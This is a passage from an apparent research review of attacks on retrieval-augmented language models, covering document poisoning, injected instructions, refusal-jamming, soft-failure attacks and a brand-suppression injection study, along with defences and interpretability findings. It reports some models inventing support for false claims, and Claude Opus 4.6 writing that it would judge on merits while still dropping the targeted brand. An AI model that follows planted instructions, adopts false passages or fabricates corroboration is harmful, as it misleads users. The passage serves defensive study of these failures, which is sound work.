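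Those figures are of little use for studying conflicts between sources. Going by the reported retrieval scores, planted passages filled 75% to 96% of the places in the prompt, so the model often saw no true evidence. The researchers therefore repeated the tests with a database that also held five passages supporting the correct answer to each question. The table shows the results on SQuAD for the three attacks whose passages still took up about half of the prompt. None of the three relies on explicit instructions to the model.

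| Attack | Aim | Success, original database | Success, true passages added | Correct answers, true passages added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | False answer | 91% | 21% | 52% |
| CorruptRAG (stronger version) | False answer | 96% | 65% | 28% |
| JamOracle | Refusal | 99% | 13% | 87% |

When about half the passages were true, the model ignored most attempts to make it refuse and answered correctly, but CorruptRAG still produced its false answer in about two-thirds of cases. A likely reason is that a passage suggesting the answer is unavailable has less effect once another passage supplies the answer, whereas the model must still choose between a false answer and the true one. The attack's aim can't be the only factor, though, because PoisonedRAG also plants a false answer and succeeded much less often than CorruptRAG. Under PoisonedRAG, 27% of replies were neither correct nor the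 planted answer, and the benchmark doesn't show how many of these were abstentions.

The effect of defences also depended on the attacker's aim. InstructRAG prompts the model to explain how the passages support its answer and to use its own knowledge if the passages are unhelpful. RobustRAG has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. The table gives attack success rates on Natural Questions with the original database.

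| Attack | Aim | No defence | InstructRAG | RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | False answer | 62% | 57% | 31% |
| CorruptRAG (stronger version) | False answer | 88% | 62% | 26% |
| Injected instruction | False answer | 94% | 41% | 28% |
| JamOracle | Refusal | 87% | 0% | 11% |
| Injected instruction | Refusal | 85% | 7% | 53% |

InstructRAG was the better defence against refusal and RobustRAG the better one against false answers, so anyone who tested attacks with only one of these aims would have chosen the wrong defence against the other. InstructRAG reduces refusals because it lets the model answer from its own knowledge when the retrieved passages look unhelpful. This helps much less against a convincing false passage, which looks helpful.

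Fewer refusals did not always mean correct answers. With InstructRAG, the model never refused under JamOracle but answered only 78% of questions correctly, compared with 99% without an attack. Many of the rest were presumably wrong answers from memory. TrustRAG held every attack in the table to 5% or less, but often by discarding all the retrieved passages, including harmless ones.

Each aim had its own set of 100 questions, which weakens the comparison. Before any attack on Natural Questions, the system correctly answered 82% of the false-answer set and 99% of the refusal set. Harder questions may explain some of the difference in how well InstructRAG worked. They are unlikely to explain the SQuAD results, because the system, with the true passages added, answered every question in both sets correctly before the attacks.

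### Replies that never reach an answer

A model can also fail by giving a fluent, relevant reply that never commits to an answer, without refusing or saying anything false. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) call this a soft failure, and in *Beyond Explicit Refusals* they designed an attack to produce it. They kept all the documents the system would otherwise have used, added a planted one, and tested only questions the system had previously answered well. GPT-4.1 mini then scored each reply for usefulness. The results below are for HotpotQA with Llama 2 7B.

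| Attack | Soft failures | Explicit refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Injected instruction | 16% | 79% |
| Refusal attack from *Machine Against the RAG*, adapted | 27% | 38% |
| PoisonedRAG, adapted | 29% | 39% |
| Attack designed for soft failures | 80% | 14% |

The researchers adapted all the older attacks to seek soft failures, so the many refusals in the first three rows count as failed attacks. The type of document affected whether a model refused or failed softly, but the outcome was hard to control. On Mistral 7B, the same kind of injected instruction produced 73% soft failures and 26% refusals. The main tests used models from 2023, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

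Soft failures include both open abstention and omission. If a model replies that sources disagree about the state's minimum wage and no figure is certain, it has openly abstained, though for a bad reason. If it describes how states set minimum wages and never mentions that a figure is available, it has omitted the answer. Both replies get usefulness scores in the same range, so the study does not show how often its attack caused omission.

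Omission can also start before the model reads anything. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) describes two ways of exploiting the software that extracts text from office files. In one, the model receives a false claim that a human reviewer would not see. In the other, the software skips text that the reviewer can see, such as a footer in a manual that gives a safety limit on pressure. The model's summary of the manual then omits the limit, though every sentence in it may be correct. No prompt or training for caution would fix this, because the model never received the missing text.

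### A brand that disappears from recommendations

*The Injection Paradox* (Paeng, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, reports the result closest to omission in a recent commercial model. Paeng gave models 40 Korean documents about wireless earbuds and asked for the best two products. Four of the documents were about Edifier, a lesser-known brand. Paeng altered one of these four, a blog review, by adding an instruction to recommend Edifier, persuasive but unsupported claims, or both. The table shows how often Edifier's earbuds made the top two.

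| The altered review | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 54% | 26% | 17% |
| Persuasive claims only | 66% | 70% | 24% |
| Instruction only | 8% | 8% | 40% |
| Instruction, persuasive claims and extra text | 0% | 2% | 67% |
| Review replaced by one of another brand | 28% | 8% | Not reported |

When the review contained all the additions, Edifier dropped out of Opus 4.6's top two in all 50 trials. The instruction alone produced most of this effect. The GPT models reacted in the opposite way. With the same additions, GPT-5.4's recommendation rate for Edifier rose from 24% to 90%. No Claude model refused to answer in the trials that Paeng checked for refusals. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 recommended other brands instead.

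A model can reasonably distrust a review that contains hidden instructions, but Opus 4.6 apparently also marked down Edifier's three untouched documents. If it had only ignored the review, Edifier should have stayed near 28%, its rate without the review. Instead, Edifier got 8% with the instruction alone and 0% with all the additions. Marking down the other documents would be justified if Edifier had planted the instruction, but the model could not know who had, and a competitor could plant one to make the brand disappear. The evidence that Sonnet 4.6 did the same is weak, because Edifier's rate was 8% both with the instruction alone and without the review.

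The additions did not make Opus 4.6 discount everything in the prompt. When Paeng put them in a document about Apple's earbuds instead, Edifier's rate with the model fell only from 54% to 46%, a difference that could be due to chance.

This is not omission as defined here, because no authoritative source established that Edifier belonged in the top two, and any list of two products leaves out most of the others. But as with an omission, the user can't tell from the answer that the model discounted a brand because of a suspicious document. If the answer disclosed this, the user could decide whether the penalty was fair.

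Paeng also had Opus 4.6 write down whether each document contained an injected instruction before it recommended products. It detected the instruction in every trial, and in 96% of trials it wrote that it would judge the product on its merits. Even so, it placed Edifier in its top two in only 4% of trials. This is better evidence of avoidance than the missing conflict warnings in the previous section, because the model had identified the problem and the brand's disappearance depended on the injected instruction. Paeng's explanation, that the model lowers its trust in the whole brand, is still a hypothesis, and the experiment covers only one type of product in one language.

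### Following instructions and believing false statements

Many attacks work by giving the model instructions, so they are weak evidence about how it handles conflicting facts. A model that answers "I don't know" or repeats a false wage may be following an instruction in a document, rather than treating the evidence as insufficient or the wage as correct. A false page with no instructions, like the altered wage page, works only if the model relies on the page's claims.

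The same defence can affect attacks with and without instructions differently. Shafran and colleagues tested StruQ, which trains a model to ignore instructions inside its documents, on 20 questions. With Mistral 7B, the success rate of attacks that used an instruction to cause refusal fell from 55–70% to 20–25%, but the rate for attacks that caused refusal without an instruction rose from 25–35% to 50–65%. StruQ also made Llama 3 8B much more resistant to attacks with instructions, but not consistently to those without. It gave an older Llama model no protection from either. In the benchmark, InstructRAG more than halved the success rate of instructions to give a false answer but barely affected that of PoisonedRAG.

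Sonnet 4.6, a newer model, shows the same division. Adding an instruction to the Edifier review cut recommendations from 26% to 8%, but adding unsupported praise raised them to 70%. A test that used only injected instructions would have missed this susceptibility to unsupported claims and made the model look far more resistant than it was.

The attacks that use no instructions still fit a single confidence threshold for answering, since one document could lower the model's confidence and another could raise its confidence in the wrong figure. Refusals on safety grounds fit less well, because a model can be sure of an answer and still decline to give it. Changing the threshold would be the wrong remedy for these refusals.

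## Evidence from inside the model

The experiments so far infer causes from what models write. With open models, researchers can also read and change the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. If adoption, abstention and omission were shown to depend on different internal processes, that would be a strong reason to expect them to need different defences. No published study appears to have traced all three in the same model. Existing studies examine adoption and abstention separately, mostly in small models, and barely cover omission.

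A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for each word or part of a word. Attention heads are components within the layers that carry information from one position in the text to another, for example from a figure in a document to the point where the model is writing its answer. Steering means adding chosen numbers to the activations while the model runs, to change its output in a particular way.

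Much of the evidence is only correlational. Researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from the model's activations whether two documents conflict, for example. If the probe succeeds, the activations differ between the two cases, but the model may not use that difference when it answers. To show that it does, researchers have to intervene, for example by switching off an attention head, and see whether the answer changes.

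### Copying from the context and recalling from memory

If a prompt says that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland, a model can copy "London" or recall "Warsaw". Following work by Yu and colleagues in 2023, Jin and colleagues proposed an early explanation in 2024, in which "context heads" do the copying and "memory heads" do the recalling. Switching off one group should then favour the answer the other group supports. If this explanation is right, adoption would have a definite location in the model, and a defence could turn down the context heads whenever a document looked suspicious.

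An attention head that makes a false answer less likely in one context can make it more likely in another. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, gave the small model Gemma 2B false information about capital cities, either in a single sentence or in a coherent paragraph. They ranked heads by how much switching each one off raised the probability of the false answer with the single sentence. Switching off two of the top four lowered that probability with the paragraph. For one of these two heads, the probability rose by 0.13 with the sentence and fell by 0.17 with the paragraph.

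The effects of switching off several heads were also not additive. With the paragraph in the prompt, the model gave the remembered answer a probability of 0.03. Switching off the most helpful head raised this to 0.12, and switching off the top three raised it to 0.24, but switching off the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Li and colleagues suggest that changing an early head alters the input to later ones, which then behave differently.

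These causal results count against fixed roles for heads, but they do not rule out consistent effects. Li and colleagues also selected heads that worked in the same direction in every kind of conflict they tried. Their method runs the model once to record those heads' outputs, then again with scaled copies of the outputs added back. This almost completely reversed the models' tendency to follow a false paragraph. However, someone has to choose whether to steer the model towards its memory or the supplied text, and steering it towards memory would also bring back outdated facts.

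In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) show that the balance between memory and context depends heavily on details that should not matter. They tested 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters on one-sentence conflicts. Changing only the wording of the question changed how often a model gave the remembered capital by up to 95 percentage points. Qwen3 14B gave it at very different rates when asked "What is the capital of" a country and when completing "Of course, the capital of" that country "is".

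Irrelevant text also changed how often models gave the false answer. When Fouilhé and colleagues put a passage about plant cells between the false statement and the question, Pythia 2.8B's share of false answers rose from 29% to 93%. The same passage reduced the share in some Qwen3 and Ministral models, by as much as 28 and 39 percentage points. Only a coherent passage supporting the false answer moved all 31 models in the same direction. A head that researchers identify with one question template may therefore not function the same way with another, and adoption rates measured with a single template may not hold for others.

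Fouilhé and colleagues also used the logit lens, which converts the activations at each layer into the answer the model would give if it stopped there. The remembered and false answers separated clearly only in the second half of the layers. This correlational result shows where a preference becomes readable but not what produces it. *Where Knowledge Collides* similarly reports that models trained on contradictory biographies became uncertain between the two versions only in the last few layers. Interventions on those models gave no evidence of attention heads that resolve conflicts in general.

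### Conflicts between documents

*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ContextConflict, a collection of 5,781 samples in which the documents disagree. Three of its six categories have a correct answer: misinformation, faulty chains of reasoning, and facts from different dates. The other three, which cover differing opinions, levels of detail, and people or things that share a name, call for a balanced summary. On misinformation, the seven models tested ranged from 27.5% correct (Llama 3.1 8B) to 61.5% (GPT-5).

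Yang and colleagues trained probes on only two models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B, to distinguish conflicting sets of documents from consistent ones. For most categories of conflict, the probes scored above 0.85 in the middle and late layers, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Conflicts over dates became detectable in earlier layers than misinformation did. The models thus appear to register many conflicts that they fail to resolve. However, each score covers all the samples in a category, so it doesn't show that a model registered the conflict in the cases it got wrong. The probes may also pick up other differences between the conflicting and consistent sets, such as the style of the passages GPT-5 wrote for some of them.

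Both models also favoured the first document. Yang and colleagues compared the activations for a full set of documents with those for each document alone. At every layer, the combined activations were closest to those for the first document, so the preference was present before the model began to write. This fits *MisleadQA*, where models adopted the false answer far more often when its passage came first.

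To test whether this preference causes errors, the researchers averaged the activations for the separate documents, subtracted the activations for the combined set, and steered the models in the resulting direction. They compared this with steering that strengthens reliance on the context as a whole. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Model and type of conflict | No steering | Towards even use of documents | Towards the context as a whole |
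|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, misinformation | 27.5% | 35.4% | 31.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, faulty reasoning | 24.8% | 37.0% | 34.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, dates | 19.5% | 38.7% | 34.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, misinformation | 51.8% | 56.0% | 52.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, faulty reasoning | 35.7% | 45.7% | 42.1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, dates | 63.2% | 64.1% | 65.5% |

Steering improved accuracy in every row. This is causal evidence that these activations affect how models handle conflicts. It is weaker evidence that the preference for the first document was the main problem, because the other form of steering also produced more than half of Llama's improvement. Using the documents evenly also doesn't help a model decide which one to believe. Finally, accuracy alone doesn't show whether the steered models adopted fewer false claims or replaced abstentions and other errors with correct answers.

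### How models decide that they don't know

The best-known account of abstention comes from Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025). As Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) summarise it in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, the model tends to refuse by default, and features that respond to familiar names suppress this tendency. If these features respond to a name but the model lacks the fact needed to answer, they can wrongly suppress refusal, and the model invents an answer. Lindsey and colleagues supported this account with interventions that produced both refusals and invented answers.

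Itai and colleagues asked whether models abstain by the same route for different reasons. They wrote pairs of questions that differed only in whether the model should abstain because the question was ambiguous, concerned something fictional, or was harmful. For each reason, they took the average activations for the two sides and subtracted one from the other:

r = (average for questions to decline) − (average for questions to answer).

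They then scaled the direction r to length 1 and added a multiple of it to the model's activations. In the middle layers of Qwen3 4B, adding r made the model abstain more, including on questions it should have answered, and subtracting r made it abstain less. Random directions had no such effect.

The three directions were mostly distinct. At the most effective layers, their cosine similarities were between 0.09 and 0.19, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Two random directions in a space of this size would typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so the three overlap more than chance would predict. The small overlap fits poorly with the idea that every abstention comes from one confidence threshold. However, part of the difference may only reflect subject matter, since a direction computed from fictional names will also contain whatever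 else distinguishes fictional names from real ones.

Although the overlap was small, the model more often answered questions about things that do not exist after Itai and colleagues subtracted the direction for harmful requests. When asked who played a fictional character in a film, it originally replied that it did not recall her, but after the change it named an invented actress. Adjusting a model to reduce needless safety refusals could therefore make it fabricate more.

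Neither account was tested with retrieved documents. If Anthropic's account extends to them, a false passage that supplies a name might suppress the default refusal as a familiar name does, while distractors would leave it in place. That would explain why Setiawan's models abstained when evidence was missing but answered when it was misleading. Nobody appears to have tested this by measuring the known-entity features with and without the false passage and then suppressing those features.

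### Missing and conflicting documents

Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test with retrieved documents in *Knowing Before Answering*. They made three versions of each of 2,391 questions, with five documents per version. In one version a document supplied the answer, in another none did, and in the third two documents gave different answers. For each of 16 models, they trained a probe on one layer to tell the versions apart just before the model began its reply. The probes were right 69% to 91% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing and 36% for a classifier that used only the words in the documents.

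The table shows the percentage of cases classified correctly by the probe and by the replies of the same models. The figures for replies are averages over four prompts that told the models when to refuse or report a conflict.

| Model | Missing: replies | Missing: probe | Conflicting: replies | Conflicting: probe | Sufficient: replies | Sufficient: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 94% | 93% | 58% | 84% | 66% | 69% |
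| OLMo 3.1 32B | 97% | 93% | 44% | 90% | 41% | 86% |
| Qwen3 4B | 66% | 87% | 76% | 94% | 73% | 85% |

Two of the models nearly always acknowledged missing evidence in their replies but often failed to report conflicts, although a probe could detect the conflicts in their activations. The failure seems to occur after these models register a conflict.

The probes may have succeeded with conflicts simply by detecting repeated text. Huq and colleagues made the second document by copying the first and replacing the answer, so only the conflicting version contained two nearly identical documents. The probes still worked when the researchers reworded the documents by translating them into another language and back, but the two copies would have remained close paraphrases. A better control would include a copy that agrees with the original.

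The probe also checks whether the evidence is sufficient, not whether it is correct. To stop models from answering from memory, Huq and colleagues replaced all the real answers with false ones, so a document with a false answer counted as sufficient evidence if nothing contradicted it. Internal hallucination detectors can have the same limitation. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) identifies features that activate when an answer is unfaithful to its documents. These features may not flag a model that repeats $11.75 from the altered page, because that answer is faithful to the page.

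Huq and colleagues also tried two interventions. In the first, they copied the activations at the probe's layer from one example into another. The probe's readings at later layers then usually matched the source example, and the generated text often changed substantially. But copying transfers everything in those activations, including details of the source question, and the measure of changed text doesn't show how many answers became refusals. In the second, they steered models towards refusing or reporting a conflict, which worked partially. They tested this only on questions where one of those replies was correct, so it is unknown how many good answers the same steering would have replaced on other questions.

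### What models write about their choice

A model's written reasoning is easier to inspect than its activations, but it is also output and may not describe how the model reached its answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models often show signs of recognising that a question has no answer and then answer it anyway.

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, compared the explanations models gave when they followed a false document with those they gave when they rejected it. Jeripity Venkata asked eight model variants 200 factual questions under varying instructions. In 71 cases, a model gave opposite answers to the same question under two sets of instructions. After removing phrases such as "the document says", Jeripity Venkata measured how similar the two explanations were. Their similarity averaged 0.784, compared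 with 0.817 when the model gave the same answer both times and 0.140 for explanations of unrelated questions.

In one pair of replies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 described Tsutomu Seki as a Japanese astronomer, the co-discoverer of a comet and a guitar teacher. It then partly accepted a document calling him a politician in one reply and rejected it in the other. The facts it recited gave little indication of whether it would accept the document. The similarity score somewhat exaggerates how alike the explanations are, because it mainly reflects subject matter, and two texts about the same person can score highly while disagreeing on the crucial point. GPT-4o was the only model whose explanations clearly changed with its answers.

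Models sometimes invented support for the falsehood. When a document placed The Hague in Douglas County, Llama 4 Maverick wrote that it had found a village of that name in Nebraska, but no such village exists. An automatic search flagged claims of independent knowledge in 15.2% of Llama's replies that adopted the document's claim, and in 3.6% to 6.2% of the other models' replies. These figures are upper limits because about 40% of the flagged replies were false alarms. Invented support makes adoption harder to spot because a second source seems to have confirmed the document.

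The models also expressed doubt in different ways. The table covers questions about obscure subjects. After the model's first answer, the user presented a contradicting source. Low confidence means the model rated its own confidence 1 or 2 out of 5. Claude and Gemini ran without extended reasoning.

| Model | Gave neither the true nor the false answer | Followed the document with low confidence |
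|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 40% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51% | 1% |

The first column, which Jeripity Venkata calls hedging, combines abstentions with new wrong answers, and Gemini's figure is high partly because of those wrong answers. Llama typically adopted the false value while expressing low confidence, which would count as plain adoption in a study that recorded only the final answer.

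Stated confidence was somewhat more informative than the arguments. On obscure subjects, models that gave a lower confidence rating were more likely to follow the document, though the ratings only weakly tracked whether the model had known the fact. Claude was an exception when told to rely on its own knowledge, because it often followed the false document with high confidence. These findings are correlational because no one changed a model's confidence to see whether its answer changed, so a low rating may accompany adoption without causing it.

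### Omission

No study appears to have looked inside a model to see why it leaves out a fact that its sources dispute. The nearest causal evidence concerns how models find facts in long documents. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) hid a sentence in a long text and looked for attention heads that attended to each word of the sentence as the model copied that word into its answer. Only about 3% to 6% of heads did this at least a tenth of the time. They called these retrieval heads.

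The hidden sentence recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park in San Francisco. When Wu and colleagues switched off some of the strongest retrieval heads, the model mentioned the sandwich but left out the park. When they switched off more, it recommended the Golden Gate Bridge. Switching off the same number of other heads had much less effect. The model thus left out a detail or invented an answer depending on how many retrieval heads were switched off, which suggests that omissions and other errors do not always have separate causes. The paper lists three types of error, none of which is abstention.

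Longer answers also depend on retrieval heads. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization*, found that switching off 100 of these heads reduced the share of Llama 2 7B's statements supported by its documents from 80% to 36%, while switching off 100 other heads left it at 77%. This measure does not count missing facts. The most common error was a partly faithful, partly invented answer, which Huang and colleagues call "incomplete hallucination". *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) reports that models without their retrieval heads tend to miss the names of people and things, which is closer to omission.

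Unlike these experiments, ContextConflict used conflicting documents, and its steering made summaries draw more evenly on their sources. Before steering, the first document accounted for 69% of the measured influence in Llama's summaries about namesakes, although there were about three documents on average. Steering reduced the unevenness score, where 0 means equal influence, from 41.5 to 30.8. The summaries may well have left out facts from documents with little influence, but the score does not measure whether particular facts were included, and the documents had equal standing.

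Retrieval heads would be a good place to start a direct test, which could extend the wage experiment proposed earlier. If the model left out the wage only when the altered page replaced an unrelated one, researchers could check whether the retrieval heads still attended to $14.20. They could then copy those heads' outputs from the run with the unrelated page into the run with the altered one. If the wage reappeared, the altered page had probably interfered with finding or copying the figure. If the heads attended to the figure in both runs and restoring their outputs made no difference, the cause would more likely be a later step that determines what the answer includes.

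## Trials of instructions and defences

Most developers don't have the access needed to steer a model's activations, so they usually add an instruction to the prompt or filter the documents before the model reads them. Either approach can reduce one failure and increase another, and a trial that reports only accuracy won't show this.

### An instruction to verify the passage

Lai and Huang (2026) found in *FutureBench* that telling models to check a passage before relying on it can make them repeat false answers more often. Their benchmark has 3,629 questions about dated news events. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote three passages of similar length in the style of a news report. The true passage supports the correct answer, the false passage supports a planted wrong answer, and the insufficient passage contains neither answer.

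About half of the questions (1,827) concern events from January 2020 to April 2024, before the training cutoffs of the five models tested on them. The other 1,802 concern events from November 2024 to April 2026, after the cutoffs of all six models in the study. Lai and Huang also asked every question without a passage, and the models answered 41% to 78% of the older questions correctly but only 1% to 10% of the recent ones.

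The main comparison is between two prompts:

- **Baseline:** the model should use both the passage and its own knowledge. The prompt warns that the passage may be incorrect and tells the model to give the answer it believes if the two conflict.
- **Verify:** the model should check whether the passage is sufficient, consistent and trustworthy. If so, it should answer from the passage, and otherwise it should abstain. The passage is the "primary basis" for the decision, though the model may use its own knowledge to spot obvious contradictions.

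The table gives each rate under Baseline and then under Verify. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available when Lai and Huang tested the older events.

| Model | Older events: adopted false answer | Older events: correct with true passage | Recent events: adopted false answer | Recent events: correct with true passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 33.9% → 87.0% | 85.8% → 64.2% | 80.5% → 94.2% | 86.2% → 83.7% |
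| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% → 74.8% | 92.3% → 62.5% | 92.0% → 91.2% | 86.9% → 78.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1% → 91.6% | 84.2% → 65.8% | 94.1% → 94.0% | 86.6% → 82.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% → 86.8% | 77.4% → 55.9% | 93.4% → 89.0% | 82.7% → 63.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% → 86.8% | 82.9% → 65.0% | 88.8% → 76.9% | 82.0% → 62.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Not tested | Not tested | 71.6% → 60.9% | 71.6% → 56.0% |

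On the older events, Verify increased adoption in all five models. The effect was largest in o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. Of the 1,825 questions that had results under both prompts, o4-mini with the false passage adopted the planted answer to 618 under Baseline and 1,588 under Verify, an increase of 53 percentage points. It adopted the answer under both prompts for 612 questions, only under Verify for 976, only under Baseline for 6, and under neither for 231.

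Of the 976 new adoptions, 707 replaced a correct answer, and the rest replaced abstentions or other errors. The instruction increased adoption more on questions that o4-mini could answer without a passage (60 points) than on the others (41 points).

With true passages, the same instruction mainly increased abstention. Under Verify, o4-mini failed to answer correctly 425 questions that it had got right under Baseline, and it abstained on 398 of them. Both failures could occur on the same question. Under Baseline, o4-mini answered 877 questions correctly whichever passage it was given. Under Verify, there were 195 of these on which it adopted the false answer when given the false passage and abstained when given the true one. GPT-5.1 did the same on 186 of 958 such questions.

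One of these questions asks which caucus the US representatives Greene and Gosar tried to form in April 2021. The answer is the America First Caucus, and the false passage calls it the Freedom First Caucus. Under Baseline, o4-mini gave the correct name with either passage. Under Verify, it gave the false name when the passage was false and abstained when the passage was true.

For recent events, adoption of the false answer fell in Claude, Llama and DeepSeek, hardly changed in GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, and rose by 14 points in o4-mini. Where it fell, the models mostly abstained instead. Claude stopped adopting the false answer to 247 questions, but abstained on 243 of them and answered 4 correctly. It also abstained on 290 questions that it had answered correctly from true passages.

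Gemini 3 Flash wrote the passages and classified the replies, and no person checked the passages or the classifications. GPT-5.1 agreed with 92% of the classifications in a balanced sample of 200, so classification errors are unlikely to explain a change as large as o4-mini's. A more important gap is that Lai and Huang report abstention on insufficient passages only for Baseline, so the published results don't show whether Verify helped most when evidence was missing.

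### Checking the passage and giving it priority

The Verify prompt tells the model both to check the passage and to base its answer on it. To separate these two instructions, Lai and Huang tested two more prompts on 902 of the recent questions. "Passage-first" tells the model to prefer the passage over its own knowledge, without asking for a check. "Soft" tells it to weigh the passage against its own knowledge, and to prefer its own knowledge if the passage seems wrong. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer.

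| Model | Baseline | Passage-first | Verify | Soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 82.3% | 97.3% | 95.6% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 93.6% | 97.0% | 92.8% | 92.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 95.1% | 97.5% | 95.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.1% | 97.0% | 92.2% | 94.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.7% | 96.7% | 79.2% | 92.0% |

Giving the passage priority raised adoption in every model, and moving from Passage-first to Verify lowered it again. In o4-mini, adoption rose 15 points with priority and fell 2 with the move to Verify, a net increase of 13 points. In Llama, it rose 6 points and then fell 17.5, a net decrease of 11.5.

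This suggests that passage priority caused the harm and that checking partly offset it. But Verify also tells the model to abstain when the passage is inadequate, whereas Passage-first lets it answer from its own knowledge, so some of the reduction under Verify may come from the instruction to abstain rather than the check. The comparison also covers only recent events, which the models mostly knew nothing about, so it doesn't show how much each part contributed to the 53-point rise on older events.

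Results from two other checking prompts weaken the case that priority alone is to blame. Both prompts let the model use its own knowledge if it judged the passage unreliable, but o4-mini still adopted the false answer 89.5% of the time with one and 93.0% with the other, compared with 82.3% under Baseline. It apparently judged most of the false passages reliable. They were fluent, relevant and consistent, so they would pass a check for those qualities.

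### A warning that the passage may be misleading

Lai and Huang also tested a prompt called Adversarial-Aware, which warns that the passage may be deliberately misleading and tells the model to trust its own knowledge if the two conflict. For older events, they looked at the questions each model had answered correctly under Baseline but falsely under Verify. With the new prompt, the models again answered between 82.5% (DeepSeek) and 98.9% (GPT-5.1) of these questions correctly. For o4-mini, the figure was 611 of 707.

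These recovery rates are weaker evidence for the warning than they seem. Baseline also tells the model to give the answer it believes, so returning to a similar rule should bring back most of the same answers. Stronger evidence is that adoption fell below its Baseline level in all five models, while accuracy with true passages changed by less than one point. The table shows adoption of false answers on older events, under Baseline and then with the warning.

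| Model | Questions it could answer alone | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 21.9% → 13.8% | 53.8% → 44.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.1% → 12.9% | 76.4% → 54.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 74.1% → 53.5% | 94.0% → 84.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.2% → 29.8% | 91.6% → 68.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.0% → 47.8% | 92.8% → 82.1% |

The warning to trust their own knowledge gave models much less protection on questions they could not answer alone. With the warning, every model adopted false answers far more often on these questions, at 44% to 84.5%, although the warning reduced adoption by less in only three of the five models. On the 902 recent questions, o4-mini still adopted 75.2% of the false answers with the warning.

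The prompt, like GRAB-RAG's memory comparison, could make a model reject a document that corrects an outdated belief. The stable accuracy with true passages is some evidence against this, but the questions ask about events, and few of the answers are likely to have changed since the models were trained.

### Testing the single-threshold account

On the single-threshold account, an instruction that only makes a model more cautious can turn answers into abstentions, but not abstentions or correct answers into false ones. Verify produced 976 new false answers in o4-mini, so it can't have worked only by raising the threshold.

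A defender of the account could reply that Verify also made the model give the passage more weight. Suppose o4-mini, shown the altered wage page, gives $14.20 a probability of 0.7 under Baseline. If Verify makes it give the page more weight, this might fall to 0.1, and the model would then adopt $11.75 unless the threshold were 90% or higher. This explains the new adoptions, but it wrongly predicts that the model will answer when the passage is true. If the official record and the model's memory agree on $14.20, giving the record more weight should make the model surer of that figure.

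On 195 questions, o4-mini abstained when given a true passage that agreed with its own knowledge, but gave the false answer when given a passage that contradicted its knowledge. If the model answered whenever its estimated probability of being right passed a single threshold, it would have to be more confident in the false answer than in the true one. That is hard to believe unless the true passages supported their answers much less clearly than the false passages did.

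However, the two failures may share a cause. If the model treated Verify as an instruction to answer only from the passage, it would repeat any answer that a false passage stated plainly. It would also abstain when a true passage only implied the answer, even if it had learned the answer in training and would have used that knowledge under Baseline. The model would still be applying a threshold, but to how well the passage supports an answer rather than how likely the answer is to be true.

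In tests on recent events, Lai and Huang also tried a prompt that restricted models to the passage. When the passage was false, o4-mini adopted the planted answer 94.8% of the time under this prompt and 94.2% under the Verify prompt. The rates for GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1 mini also differed by no more than two percentage points between the two prompts. The true passages may have been unclear, because the automatic check required only that they contain the correct answer. Lai and Huang acknowledge that a passage can contain the words of an answer without supporting it.

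The reading fits Claude and Llama less well. Claude adopted 88.5% of the false answers when restricted to the passage but 60.9% under Verify, and Llama adopted 91.0% and 76.9%, so both models used the check to reject some passages. Nearly all the false answers they stopped adopting became abstentions, as the single-threshold account would predict. That account may therefore describe these two models reasonably well on events they don't know about, even though it fails for o4-mini on events that o4-mini knows about.

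Another small test shows that o4-mini made little use of its own knowledge under Verify. Lai and Huang took 31 recent questions that the model had answered correctly alone and under Baseline but falsely under Verify. They asked it to state what it knew, compare this with the passage and then answer. It still gave the false answer 27 times, without mentioning its earlier answer or any conflict.

Running the passage-only prompt on the older true passages would help decide between the explanations. If o4-mini abstained on mostly the same 398 questions, the passage-only rule would account for both adoption and unnecessary abstention in this setting. The remedy for both would then be to change which source the model may use, and demanding more confidence would make the abstentions worse. If o4-mini answered those questions, the request to check would more likely be the cause of the abstentions.

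### How MIRAGE filters claims before the model answers

Filtering the documents avoids relying on the model to apply an instruction correctly. Eletter, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, designed a filter for long answers, where a few false sentences may be mixed with many true ones. It assumes that true claims tend to recur across sources, while false ones tend to contradict other claims. It needs no training and works as follows:

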